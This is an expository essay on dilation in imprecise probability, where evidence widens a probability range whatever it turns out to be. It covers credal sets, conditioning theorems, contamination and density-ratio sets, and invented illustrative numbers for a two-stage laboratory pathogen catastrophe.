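# Dilation: how evidence about one stage of a catastrophe can widen the probability range for the whole

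## Probability ranges, conditioning and a two-stage catastrophe estimate

When people state the probability of an event as a range, say from 2 to 15 per cent, instead of a single number, new evidence can widen the range whatever the evidence turns out to be. This effect is called dilation. Statisticians and philosophers have mostly studied it with coin tosses, but it can also affect estimates of the risk of a catastrophe, especially when the estimate has several parts.

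One way to estimate such a risk is to split the catastrophe into stages, events that must all occur for the catastrophe to occur. With two stages, let A be the first, B the second and C the catastrophe, which happens only if A and B both happen. For a pandemic that starts in a laboratory, A might be the escape of a pathogen and B its spread beyond control. Then

P(C) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where the last term is the probability of the second stage on the assumption that the first has occurred. Suppose that P(A) lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and P(B given A) between 0.2 and 0.5. (These numbers, like all the risk numbers below, are inventions for illustration.) If any value in one range can go with any value in the other, P(C) runs from 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

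That "if" matters because a pair of ranges does not show which values belong together. Suppose the two ranges come from two experts. One gives 0.1 for the first stage and 0.5 for the second, and the other gives 0.3 and 0.2. The range for each stage is the same as before, but the products are now 0.05 and 0.06, so the experts almost agree about the catastrophe. The theory therefore starts from sets of complete probability functions and derives the ranges from them.

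### Why someone might hold a set of probabilities

A probability function assigns a number to every event under discussion and every combination of those events. A set of probabilities, or credal set, contains all the probability functions, called measures, that a person or group treats as compatible with the evidence. The probability functions of the two experts above form a set with two measures.

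Scant data is one reason to hold such a set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes someone who has seen a coin land heads in roughly half of a hundred tosses, and is then given a second coin she knows nothing about. With a single probability function, she would probably assign heads 0.5 for both coins. With a set, she can keep 0.5 for the tested coin and allow anything from 0 to 1 for the unknown one. A defender of single numbers can reply that one more toss will hardly change her probability for the tested coin but may change the other a lot. This is true but doesn't explain why many people would rather bet on the tested coin now, before any more tosses.

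An analyst may also lack data on how two events are related. Suppose the analyst has good estimates of P(A) = 0.3 and P(B) = 0.4, where P(B) is the overall probability of B, not its probability given A. Pedersen and Wheeler state in *Demystifying Dilation* that the probability of both events, P(C), is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1, or 0 if that sum is negative, and at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B). Here P(C) can be anything from 0 to 0.3. An analyst who multiplies 0.3 by 0.4 and reports 0.12 has assumed that the stages are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other.

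Disagreement among experts is another reason to use a set of probability measures. Averaging the experts' opinions can produce a view that none of them holds. For example, two experts might both consider A and B independent, but one gives each stage a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities for C average 5/18, or about 0.28. Their average for each stage is 1/2, so C would have a probability of 1/4 if the stages were independent under the averaged opinion. The averaged opinion therefore makes A and B dependent, although both experts consider them independent. A set containing both measures preserves what the experts agree on.

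Finally, a set may represent an incomplete answer. An expert may have time to say only that P(B given A) is above 0.2 and below 0.5, and the set then contains every probability measure consistent with what she said. Statisticians call this partial elicitation. I. J. Good, a British statistician and early advocate of ranges, seems to have thought along these lines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, interpreters take him to hold that people need ranges because they have only imperfect access to their own beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi had a different reason for using ranges, which was that a person can know her own opinion perfectly clearly and still judge that the evidence warrants no single number.

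Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that when a set of probabilities comes from partially eliciting someone's opinion, asking more questions can shrink the set, and dilation then fades away. When the set already represents her whole opinion, more questions can't narrow it, so dilation remains.

### Lower and upper probabilities, and how they change

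The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any measure in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the largest. The range is the interval between them, and its width is their difference. In the opening calculation, the lower probability of C is 0.02, the upper probability is 0.15 and the width is 0.13. The lower probability that the catastrophe does not happen is 1 minus the upper probability of C, which is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85.

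The evidence is an inspector's report on the laboratory, which will be either bad (E) or good ("not E"). These two findings form a partition, a list of possible findings of which exactly one will turn out to be true. A partition can have more than two findings, such as a bad, a middling and a good report.

For a single measure, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability P(A given E) as P(A and E) divided by P(E). The usual rule for a set of measures is to apply this to each one and keep all the results, leaving out measures that gave the finding E a probability of zero. This is called measure-by-measure conditioning here, and statisticians also call it full Bayesian or generalized Bayes updating.

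Suppose one measure gives A a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.3. Under both, a bad report has a probability of 0.8 if an escape is coming and 0.2 if it is not. On the first measure, the probability of a bad report is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so after a bad report the probability of A is 0.08 / 0.26, or about 0.31. On the second measure, it is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The bad report moves the range for A from 0.1–0.3 to 0.31–0.63, and its width grows from 0.2 to 0.32. After a good report, the two values are about 0.03 and 0.10, and the width shrinks to 0.07.

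On the first measure, a bad report (probability 0.26) raises the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.31, and a good report (probability 0.74) lowers it to 0.03. The average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of the reports, is again 0.1. For any single probability function and any finite partition, the present probability equals the weighted average of its possible updated values. Someone with a single probability therefore cannot expect it to rise, or to fall, whatever the evidence turns out to be. It also cannot dilate, because a single number has no width before or after the evidence.

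### The definition of dilation

A partition dilates an event when, for every finding in the partition, the event's new probability range includes all of the old range and extends beyond it on at least one side. The dilation is strict when every finding lowers the lower probability and raises the upper probability.

Suppose, for example, that two experts both put P(C) at 0.06 and agree that reports of near misses in laboratories are as likely as not to rise next year (E). One thinks a rise would mean that staff have become more watchful, and would lower P(C) to 0.02 after a rise and raise it to 0.10 without one. The other thinks a rise would mean that more is going wrong, and would raise P(C) to 0.10 after a rise and lower it to 0.02 without one. Whether or not reports rise, the experts' shared estimate of 0.06 widens to a range of 0.02 to 0.10.

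Neither expert breaks the rule about averages, since 0.02 and 0.10 average to 0.06 for both of them. The range widens whether or not there is a rise because the experts disagree in opposite directions in the two cases. The first gives the lower value after a rise, and the second gives it without one. They also disagreed from the start about the probability that a rise and the catastrophe both occur, which is 0.01 for the first expert and 0.05 for the second. In a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis wrote that dilation in general reveals uncertainty already present in the joint probabilities and does not create any, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed with him.

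The table sets this case beside two variants. Each has two measures, and both measures give E a probability of one half.

| | P(C given E) | P(C given not E) | Range before | Range after E | Range after not E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict dilation | 0.02 and 0.10 | 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.06 only | 0.02–0.10 | 0.02–0.10 |
| Dilation, but not strict | 0.07 and 0.04 | 0.01 and 0.08 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.01–0.08 |
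| Pseudo-dilation | 0.02 and 0.08 | 0.06 and 0.04 | 0.04–0.06 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.04–0.06 |

In the middle row, the lower bound stays at 0.04 after E, so the dilation is not strict. In the bottom row, the range widens after E but does not change after "not E". Pedersen and Wheeler call this pseudo-dilation, and it does not count as dilation under the definition above. They use "weak dilation" for cases where each new range contains the old one but need not be wider. Terms vary between authors. Pedersen and Wheeler reserve "dilation" for the strict form and call the form in which at least one bound moves "near dilation".

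Adding every weighted average of the two measures to the set would not change any of the bounds in the table, before or after the evidence, so leaving out the measures in between makes no difference here.

The words "for every finding" distinguish dilation from the more ordinary case in which only a surprising finding widens the range. Suppose one measure gives C a probability of 0.04 and another gives it 0.06, and both give some alarming finding a probability of only 0.05. If the alarm comes, the first measure's probability for C drops to 0.02, perhaps because the alarm would bring in new safeguards, and the second's rises to 0.50. The range widens from 0.04–0.06 to 0.02–0.50. If the alarm does not come, which is much more likely on both measures, the probabilities must be about 0.041 and 0.037 for each measure's weighted average to match its original value, and the range is much narrower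 than before. So in this case, unlike in dilation, nobody could know before the finding that the range would widen.

We choose both the set of probability measures and the rule of conditioning each one separately. In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele explore whether a different updating rule, or a limit on which sets count as reasonable, could avoid or reduce dilation.

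### Three kinds of widening

It is easy to hear that an estimate "got less certain" and think of dilation, when any of three things may have happened.

A new probability range can be wider than the old one without containing it. After the bad inspection report, the range for A went from 0.1–0.3 to 0.31–0.63, which is wider but does not overlap the old range. Both measures now assign an escape a higher probability than either did before, so the group has clearly learned something about A, even though its members' probabilities are further apart.

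Alternatively, the new range may contain the old one and extend beyond it. Dilation requires this to happen after every possible finding, so a single updated range is not enough to establish it. One must also work out what the range would have been after the findings that did not occur.

Both descriptions concern the range of one event. Stewart and Nielsen show in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that whether the measures in a set drift apart as a whole is a separate matter. They take the largest gap between any two measures on any event, and call it "distention" when that gap grows whichever finding is made. In one of their examples, the gap between two measures is 0.1 at first, about 0.17 after one finding and about 0.11 after the other, yet no event dilates. In another, an event dilates from 0.5 to a range of 0.1–0.9 while the largest gap stays at 0.8. A group that worries about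 one catastrophe should therefore look at the range for that catastrophe, since the overall distance between its members' opinions can mislead in either direction.

The remaining possibility is that the set of measures has grown. Suppose the group with the range 0.02–0.15 hears that pathogens can also leave the building in waste water, a route none of its members had thought of. They now accept a further measure, with P(A) = 0.5 and P(B given A) = 0.5, which puts P(C) at 0.25. The new range, 0.02–0.25, contains the old one, as it would in dilation, but the group has not conditioned on anything. Conditioning updates each measure or drops it, and never adds one. There was no partition either, because the group could not have listed in advance a possibility it was unaware of. The philosopher Richard Bradley counts such unawareness, and ignorance of relevant contingencies, among the reasons people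 have only an imperfect view of their own opinions. The remedy for unawareness is a longer list of hypotheses, which differs from the remedy for dilation.

### Early history

The study of dilation began with an objection to a theorem on the value of free evidence, which Good published in 1967. Levi and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld wrote to him with an example of dilation that seemed to count against the theorem when probabilities are ranges. Good's 1974 reply, "A little learning can be dangerous", mentioned the correspondence and was the first published record of the effect.

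Statisticians later came across dilation while working on other problems. Wasserman and Seidenfeld mention Michael Lavine, who found it during his 1987 doctoral thesis while testing how much certain predictions depended on the choice of starting probabilities. They also mention Weichselberger and Pöhlmann, who found it around 1990 in a scenario for an expert system, a program that reasons from specialists' knowledge. The pair advised against gathering the information that causes it.

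Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought together the scattered work on probability ranges and popularized the term "imprecise probability". It also contains the now-standard example of dilation, in which a coin is tossed twice and the connection between the tosses is unknown. *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (Seidenfeld and Wasserman, 1993) was the first systematic study of dilation. It investigated the conditions under which dilation occurs and described a class of sets of probabilities that are immune to it.

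## Two coin tosses with an unknown connection: when dilation occurs

In Walley's example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second result may depend on the first. Nobody knows how strong the connection is, or whether heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more or less likely. Each toss taken alone has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads.

Let x be the probability that both tosses land heads. It fixes the probabilities of the other three combinations:

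| | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | x | 1/2 − x |
| First toss tails | 1/2 − x | x |

Probabilities can't be negative, so x, the probability that both tosses land heads, lies between 0 and 1/2, and the set contains one measure for each value of x. If the second toss lands heads, the probability that the first did too is x divided by 1/2, or 2x. If the second lands tails, the probability that the first landed heads is 1 − 2x. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, both of these probabilities range from 0 to 1. Seeing the second toss, whichever way it lands, therefore widens the probability that the first landed heads from exactly 1/2 to the full range from 0 to 1.

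At x = 0 the two tosses always differ, and at x = 1/2 they always match. Pedersen and Wheeler suggest reading these as two opposed hypotheses about how the second toss works. If the second toss lands heads, heads on the first is certain under the matching hypothesis and impossible under the differing one. If the second lands tails, the reverse is true.

Dilation can also occur when the connection is partly known. If x lies between 0.2 and 0.3, either result of the second toss widens the probability of heads on the first from 0.5 to 0.4–0.6. But if x is at least 0.3, so that the tosses tend to match, heads on the second toss gives a range of 0.6–1 and tails gives 0–0.4. Neither range contains 0.5, so dilation does not occur.

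### A rule for a precise starting probability

The same reasoning works for any event A, such as the first stage of a catastrophe, and any two findings, E and "not E". Say that E raises A under a measure if P(A given E) is greater than P(A), and lowers A if it is smaller. Because P(A) is a weighted average of its two possible updated values, a measure under which E raises A is also one under which "not E" lowers it. (Assume throughout that every measure gives every finding a probability above 0.)

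Suppose that all the measures agree on P(A). Then strict dilation occurs exactly when E raises the probability of A under some measures and lowers it under others. In that case, E moves some values above the shared starting probability and others below it. "Not E" does the same, but the values that rose given E now fall, and those that fell now rise. Otherwise, the values after E are either all at or above the starting probability or all at or below it, so the range cannot extend both ways. The experts in the previous section who disagreed about what a rise in near-miss reports would mean are an example of strict dilation.

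For the same uncertainty about the connection, a rarer finding widens the range more. Let d be P(A and E) − P(A) × P(E), which is zero when A and E are independent. Learning E changes the probability of A by d / P(E), and learning "not E" changes it by −d / P(not E). Suppose, with invented numbers, that P(A) is 0.2, P(E) is 0.1 and d may be anything from −0.01 to 0.01. The range for A is then 0.1 to 0.3 after E, and about 0.189 to 0.211 after "not E".

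With three or more possible findings, strict dilation requires the measures to disagree about every finding in a way that widens the range. Suppose an inspector's report may be bad, middling or good, with a probability of 1/3 each, and P(A) is 0.2. Under one measure, the probability of A after each of these reports is 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05 respectively. Under another, it is 0.30, 0.05 and 0.25. A middling or good report widens the range to 0.05–0.25, but after a bad report both measures give exactly 0.30, so strict dilation does not occur.

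### The theorems of 1993

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's 1993 paper covers the more general case, in which P(A) may be a range and the partition may have any number of findings. Pedersen and Wheeler restate three of its theorems, all of which have short proofs.

If a set of probability measures contains all the weighted averages of its members, and a partition strictly dilates A, then for each finding E in the partition the set contains a measure that makes A and E independent. The proof uses the fact that the lower probability of A falls after E. Some measure in the set must therefore have a value of P(A given E) below the old lower probability, and so below its own P(A). Since the upper probability rises, another measure has a value of P(A given E) above its own P(A). As the weight in a mixture of these two measures shifts gradually from the first to the second, the difference P(A and E) −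 P(A) × P(E) changes continuously from negative to positive, so it is zero for some mixture.

For example, neither of the near-miss experts considers the reports and the catastrophe independent, but an even mixture of their opinions gives the catastrophe a probability of 0.06 whether or not reports rise.

The proof also shows how a group can rule out strict dilation. If E raises the probability of A under every measure, however slightly, then the lower probability of A cannot fall after E. Independence alone does not cause dilation, because if A and E are independent under every measure, each measure keeps its old probability for A and the range does not change. Dilation becomes a risk when independence is only one of several possibilities, and E raises the probability of A under some measures and lowers it under others.

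Another theorem describes the measures at the edges of the new range. When the finding E strictly dilates A, it lowers the probability of A under any measure that gives A its new lower probability, and raises it under any measure that gives A its new upper probability. The lower case holds because P(A given E) is below the old lower probability, which is no greater than P(A) under the same measure.

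Both theorems give necessary conditions for dilation. The remaining theorem gives a sufficient condition, which has two parts. The first is that, for every possible finding, at least one of the measures that give A its old lower probability is one under which that finding makes A less likely. This ensures that A's lower probability falls whatever the finding. The second is that, for every possible finding, at least one of the measures that give A its old upper probability is one under which that finding makes A more likely, which ensures that the upper probability always rises.

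Suppose two measures put P(A) at 0.2, two put it at 0.4, and all four put P(E) at 0.5. In each pair, learning E raises the probability of A by 0.1 under one measure and lowers it by 0.1 under the other, and learning "not E" does the reverse. The range for A widens from 0.2–0.4 to 0.1–0.5 whether we learn E or "not E".

### Disagreement about A as well as about the evidence

Dilation can also occur when the sufficient condition fails. The table shows one measure paired with each of two others, and all three measures give E a probability of one half.

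| | P(A) | P(A given E) | P(A given not E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Second measure, close to the first | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Second measure, further away | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

With the close second measure, the range for A widens from 0.40–0.42 to 0.30–0.52 after E and to 0.32–0.50 after "not E". This is strict dilation, even though only one measure gives A the original lower probability, and "not E" raises the probability of A under that measure. With the further measure, the range widens from 0.40–0.55 to 0.30–0.65 after E but narrows to 0.45–0.50 after "not E", so A does not dilate.

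Wasserman and Seidenfeld found the condition for dilation in sets like these. Suppose that E raises the probability of A under the measure that starts with the higher P(A) and lowers it under the other, and that d has the same size, ignoring its sign, under both. Strict dilation then occurs if and only if the size of d is greater than the gap between the two values of P(A) multiplied by the larger of the two values of P(not E). In the table, d has size 0.05. The threshold is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 for the close pair, which therefore dilates, and 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the further pair, which does not. So when members of a group already disagree a good deal about A, they can also disagree about whether E raises or lowers its probability without causing dilation.

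In 2014, Pedersen and Wheeler claimed to have found a complete characterization of dilation for any set of measures and any partition. Their condition extends the 1993 theorem about the edges of the new range. They claimed that A dilates exactly when every finding meets two requirements. The finding must lower the probability of A under all the measures whose updated probability for A is close enough to the new lower probability, and it must raise the probability of A under all those whose updated probability is close enough to the new upper probability.

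The claim is half right. Whenever dilation occurs, the condition holds, but Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that it can hold without dilation. Their example uses two measures and all the mixtures of them:

| | P(A) | P(A given E) | P(A given not E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First measure | 0.625 | 0.273 | 0.923 |
| Second measure | 0.250 | 0.833 | 0.056 |
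| Range | 0.250–0.625 | 0.273–0.833 | 0.056–0.923 |

The first measure gives the lower probability of A after E. Under this measure, E reduces the probability of A from 0.625 to 0.273, and mixtures close to it also give a reduction. The second measure and its neighbours meet the requirement for the upper probability, and the corresponding requirements also hold for "not E". Yet the lower probability of A rises after E, from 0.250 to 0.273, so the new range does not contain the old one.

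The example works because updating can lower a measure's probability a lot and still leave it above the lowest starting probability in the set. Pedersen and Wheeler's proof needed a measure whose updated probability was close to the new bound, but used one whose starting probability was close to it. In 2015 they published a version that set a limit on how close is close enough, but Nielsen and Stewart showed that the same example is a counterexample to that version too.

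A correct condition for two findings had existed since the 1990s. Wasserman and Seidenfeld compare a measure's updated probability with the old bound of the whole set, not just with that measure's own starting probability. When all the measures agree on P(A), that bound equals each measure's starting probability, which is why the rule for a precise starting probability is so simple.

### The shape of the set

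Many sets of probabilities consist of a single base measure and others around it that allow for error. Statisticians often use a contamination set, which contains every measure made by mixing, say, 90 per cent of the base with 10 per cent of any probability function.

Suppose that under the base P(A) is 0.5, P(E) is 0.5, and A and E are independent. The arbitrary 10 per cent may fall entirely outside A or entirely on it, so P(A) ranges from 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. If E occurs, the base contributes 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 each to "A and E" and "E without A". P(A given E) is lowest, at 0.225 / 0.55 or about 0.41, when the arbitrary part falls wholly on "E without A", and highest, at 0.325 / 0.55 or about 0.59, when it falls wholly on "A and E". The calculation for "not E" is the same, so the range widens from 0.45–0.55 to 0.41–0.59 whether or not E occurs.

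Half of the base's probability was assigned to the finding that did not occur and is now ruled out, but all of the arbitrary part may remain. The arbitrary part can then make up as much as 0.10 / 0.55, or 18 per cent, of the remaining probability. With a base probability of 0.01 for A, which is closer to the figures people give for catastrophes, the range widens from 0.009–0.109 to about 0.008–0.190. Nearly all of the widening is upwards.

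Whenever A and E are independent under the base distribution, a contamination set dilates A, however small the arbitrary part is. If the arbitrary part is 1 per cent instead of 10, learning whether E occurred still widens the range for A from 0.495–0.505 to 0.490–0.510.

A density-ratio set behaves differently. It contains the measures obtained by reweighting the scenarios in the base so that no scenario's weight is more than k times any other's. Its effect is easiest to see in odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The lowest odds on A come from giving weight 1 to every scenario where A happens and weight k to the rest, which divides the base odds by k. The highest odds are the base odds multiplied by k.

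Before E, the odds on A range from o/k to o × k, where o is the base odds. After E, the same calculation on the remaining scenarios gives a range from o′/k to o′ × k, where o′ is the new base odds. Both ends of the range move up if o′ is larger than o, move down if it is smaller, and stay the same if the two are equal. The new range therefore can't contain the old one and extend beyond it, so density-ratio sets never dilate.

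Seidenfeld and Wasserman proved in 1993 that, within a certain class, these are the only sets that never do. The class consists of sets around the uniform measure on the interval from 0 to 1, which gives stretches of equal length equal probability. Wasserman and Seidenfeld list the other restrictions:

- The set must be closed and convex, meaning roughly that it includes its own boundary and all weighted averages of its measures.
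- Its measures must have bounded densities.
- If it contains a density, it must also contain every rearrangement of it, that is, every density that takes the same values over the same total lengths but in different places.
- It must contain more than the uniform measure itself.

The theorem leaves open what happens for sets that favour one region over another, as an expert's opinions usually would.

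The next table compares four kinds of set. In each, an event with a base probability of 0.5 starts with a range of 0.45–0.55. Under the base, A and E are independent and P(E) is 0.5, so the new range is the same after either finding.

| Set around the base | Base 0.5: before | Base 0.5: after | Base 0.01: before | Base 0.01: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination, 10% arbitrary | 0.45–0.55 | 0.41–0.59 | 0.009–0.109 | 0.008–0.190 |
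| Total variation: no event's probability differs from the base by more than 0.05 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.40–0.60 | 0–0.060 | 0–0.110 |
| Pari-mutuel: no event's probability exceeds 1.1 times the base | 0.45–0.55 | 0.39–0.61 | 0–0.011 | 0–0.012 |
| Density ratio, k = 11/9 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.45–0.55 | 0.008–0.012 | 0.008–0.012 |

For an even chance, all four sets have the same starting range, but three of them dilate and the last, the density-ratio set, does not. A much larger density-ratio set doesn't dilate either. With k = 9, the range for an even chance is 0.1–0.9 both before and after the finding.

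The right-hand columns show why an analyst should not choose a density-ratio set merely to escape dilation. With k = 11/9, using that set amounts to claiming that an estimated 1 per cent chance of catastrophe is off by no more than about a fifth either way, whereas the contamination set allows the true figure to be nearly 11 per cent. The choice between them should depend on how good the evidence for the base is.

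### Nearly-linear models

The contamination, total-variation and pari-mutuel sets are all nearly-linear models. In such a model, the lower probability of an event A is b × P₀(A) + a, where P₀ is the base measure, and the upper probability is another linear function of P₀(A) with the same slope. Both are cut off at 0 and 1. A contamination set in which 10 per cent is arbitrary has a = 0 and b = 0.9. *Dilation properties of coherent Nearly-Linear models* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2021) replaced the separate conditions for dilation that earlier work had found for such sets with a single one.

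When there are two possible findings, E and not E, and the cut-offs have no effect, A dilates if and only if P₀(A given E) and P₀(A given not E) both lie within the old range for A. Dilation here means at least that each new range contains the old one. The evidence may move the base estimate, but only within the margin of error around it.

For a rare event, that margin can be tiny on one side. The contamination set with a base probability of 0.01 has a range of 0.009–0.109. If E now carries a little information about A, so that the base rises to 0.012 after E and falls to 0.008 after "not E", A does not dilate, because 0.008 is outside the old range. But the new range is about 0.010–0.192 after E and 0.007–0.188 after "not E". The width grows from 0.10 to 0.18 either way, exactly as much as when E carried no information under the base.

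Pelessoni and Vicig use the term "imprecision increase" when the range widens after every possible finding, whether or not the new ranges contain the old one. This happens with contamination sets for any partition in which no finding settles whether A occurs. It probably matters more than strict dilation to someone who wants a narrower estimate, because a range that changes from 0.009 to 0.109 into 0.010 to 0.192 is much wider even though its lower bound has risen.

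A test also cannot dilate an uncertain event A if even one of its possible results would prove A or rule it out, because that result would leave A with a probability of 1 or 0. A finer partition is more likely to include a conclusive result, and Pelessoni and Vicig conclude that fine partitions dilate fewer events.

In contamination sets, reporting results more coarsely cannot remove dilation altogether. Wasserman and Seidenfeld state that if a partition with many findings dilates A, one can always group the findings into two classes that also dilate A. Pelessoni and Vicig extend this to more of the family, under conditions that keep the lower probabilities away from the cut-off at zero. If A is also independent of every finding under the base, every possible grouping dilates A.

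In one example, there are three possible findings. An event's probability range widens from 0.405–0.705 to about 0.09–1 after the first finding, 0–1 after the second, and 0.17–0.83 after the third. Merging the first two findings produces a range of about 0.29–0.96, which is narrower than the range from either one alone but still much wider than the original. Merging any other two also leaves the event dilated.

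They also looked for the opposite effect, in which the range narrows whatever the finding. They call it constriction and found it very hard to obtain in these models.

### Measuring the extent of dilation

In papers from 1994 and 1997, Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman proposed a measure of how severe dilation is. For each possible finding, they subtract the width of the old probability range from the width of the new one. The smallest of these differences is the extent of dilation, the least widening that any finding can produce. In the two-toss case it is 1, the largest possible value. In the contamination example with a base probability of 0.5, it is about 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.08.

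Pedersen and Wheeler point out that a positive value does not prove dilation. The slightly informative finding above also has an extent of 0.08, but not all of its new ranges contain the old one. They proposed multiplying the measure by a factor that equals 1 if there is dilation and 0 if there is not. But they based this factor on their characterization, and in Nielsen and Stewart's example it equals 1 although A does not dilate, so it is safer to check the definition directly for each finding.

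The smallest widening also doesn't reflect how much a rare finding can widen the range. In a contamination set with an arbitrary share of 0.10, the new width is 0.10 / (0.9 × P₀(E) + 0.10), which grows as E becomes less likely. If P₀(E) is 0.1, the width goes from 0.10 to about 0.53 after E and to about 0.11 after "not E". The extent of dilation is therefore only about 0.01, even though E makes the range about five times as wide. Pelessoni and Vicig show that the most probable finding also determines the extent in the wider family, excluding findings that push a bound to 0 or 1.

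### How often dilation affects an event of interest

Wasserman and Seidenfeld state a theorem that, given any event whose probability is a range strictly between 0 and 1, one can use two independent coins to construct another event that dilates. This holds even for sets of probabilities that were immune to dilation before the coins were added.

Suppose the catastrophe C has a probability of 0.02–0.15, and two coins are tossed that have nothing to do with it. One is fair and the other lands heads with a probability of 0.45. If the fair coin lands heads, a bet pays out when C occurs or the other coin lands heads. If the fair coin lands tails, the bet pays out when neither happens. The probability that C occurs or the other coin lands heads is between 0.461 and 0.533. Whatever the exact value, the bet has an even chance of paying out before the fair coin is tossed. But the probability of a payout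 becomes 0.461–0.533 if the fair coin lands heads and 0.468–0.539 if it lands tails.

The event that dilates is a contrived bet, and the probability of C has not changed. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a particular event of interest will dilate. Wasserman and Seidenfeld wrote in 1994 that they had no measure of how often this happens. Robust Bayesians are statisticians who check their conclusions against a whole set of starting probabilities. Wasserman and Seidenfeld advised them not to worry about dilation for the time being, but not to dismiss it either.

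They did find a case in which more careful work at the start makes dilation rarer. Suppose someone wants to know how often a procedure fails. She divides the possible failure frequencies into ten equal bands, gives each band a probability of exactly 0.1, and leaves open how the probability is spread inside each band. Then she watches one trial. For the band from 0.4 to 0.5, the probability becomes about 0.07–0.11 if the procedure fails and about 0.09–0.13 if it works. Both ranges contain 0.1, so the probability dilates. For the band from 0 to 0.1, it becomes 0–0.02 after a failure and about 0.17–0.22 after a success. Neither range contains 0.1, so the probability of this band does not dilate.

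A failure clearly counts against the lowest frequencies and in favour of the highest. The direction of the evidence is in doubt only near the middle, where it depends on how the probability is distributed inside the bands. With ten bands, only the middle two dilate, and their combined probability is 0.2. With a hundred bands, still only the middle two dilate, and their combined probability falls to 0.02.

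## Learning whether, and in what form, the first stage occurs

Learning whether the first stage, A, has happened can't dilate the probability range for the catastrophe, C, because if A has not happened, every measure gives C a probability of 0. The same is true of learning whether any other necessary stage has happened.

Learning that the first stage has occurred can still widen the range a great deal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that P(A) is exactly 0.1 and P(B given A) lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so that P(C) lies between 0.01 and 0.05. If A occurs, the range for C becomes ten times as wide, running from 0.1 to 0.5. But the analyst knows as much about the second stage as she did before. The range is wider only because she no longer multiplies the second stage's probability by 0.1, and the upper bound is still five times the lower bound.

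Whenever P(A) is precise, learning that A has occurred divides the width of the range for P(C) by P(A). Here the width has a 0.1 probability of rising from 0.04 to 0.4 and a 0.9 probability of falling to 0, so its expected value is still 0.04. Width therefore depends on both how probable the catastrophe is and how much anyone knows about it. If P(A) is 0.001 and nobody knows anything about the second stage, P(C) ranges from 0 to 0.001, which looks like a precise estimate.

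When P(A) is itself a range, an escape can also change the ratio of the upper bound to the lower. In the opening calculation, the range is 0.02–0.15, a ratio of 7.5. After an escape, A is no longer uncertain, so the range is 0.2–0.5 and the ratio falls to 2.5. For the two experts who gave C probabilities of 0.05 and 0.06, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 2.5, because their disagreements about the two stages had almost cancelled out and an escape resolves only the disagreement about the first.

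Learning whether A has occurred can't dilate C, but it can dilate B. Suppose B can also happen without A, as when a pathogen spreads from wild animals, and an analyst knows only that P(A) = 0.3 and P(B) = 0.4. If A occurs, the probability of B could be anything from 0 to 1. If A does not occur, the probability of B lies between about 0.14 and 0.57. Both ranges extend above and below 0.4.

### Two forms of the first stage

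Learning what form the first stage would take is different from learning whether it occurs. Suppose a laboratory holds one of two strains of a pathogen, each equally likely, and the probability of an escape is 0.1 with either. Let E be the finding that the laboratory holds strain 1. Records of past escapes, half of them of each strain, give a P(B given A) of 0.3, but they do not identify the strain in each escape. P(C) is therefore exactly 0.03.

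Let x be the probability that an escape of strain 1 spreads beyond control, and y the same probability for strain 2. The analyst knows only that x and y average 0.3. They therefore sum to 0.6, and each can be anything from 0 to 0.6. Once the laboratory names its strain, P(C) is either 0.1 times x or 0.1 times y. P(C) was exactly 0.03 before, and now it ranges from 0 to 0.06. The range widens in this way whichever strain the laboratory names, which makes this a case of strict dilation. Learning that the strain is strain 1 makes the catastrophe more likely under some measures and less likely under others.

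### Bounds for strains that are not equally common

Now let q be the probability of strain 1 and m the average, P(B given A). Then

q × x + (1 − q) × y = m, and so x = (m − (1 − q) × y) / q.

The value of x is lowest when y is 1 and highest when y is 0. Since x is a probability, it must also stay between 0 and 1. It therefore runs

from (m + q − 1) / q, or 0 if that is negative, to m / q, or 1 if that is greater than 1.

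The limits for y are the same, with q and 1 − q swapped. These limits follow from the Fréchet bounds, the limits in the first section on the probability that two events both occur. Here the two events are "the escape is of strain 1" and "it spreads beyond control", and dividing the probability of both by q gives the probability of spread for strain 1 alone.

The table keeps m at 0.3 and P(A) at 0.1, so P(C) is 0.03 in every row before the laboratory names its strain.

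| Probability of strain 1 | Range for x | Range for y | P(C) if strain 1 | P(C) if strain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0–0.6 | 0–0.6 | 0–0.06 | 0–0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0–1 | 0–0.43 | 0–0.10 | 0–0.043 |
| 0.2 | 0–1 | 0.13–0.38 | 0–0.10 | 0.013–0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0–1 | 0.22–0.33 | 0–0.10 | 0.022–0.033 |

We can infer little about a rare strain from an average, because the strain hardly contributed to it, and much more about a common one. But every row is a case of strict dilation. If m and q are both strictly between 0 and 1, m / q is greater than m, and (m + q − 1) / q is less than m by (1 − m)(1 − q) / q, which is positive.

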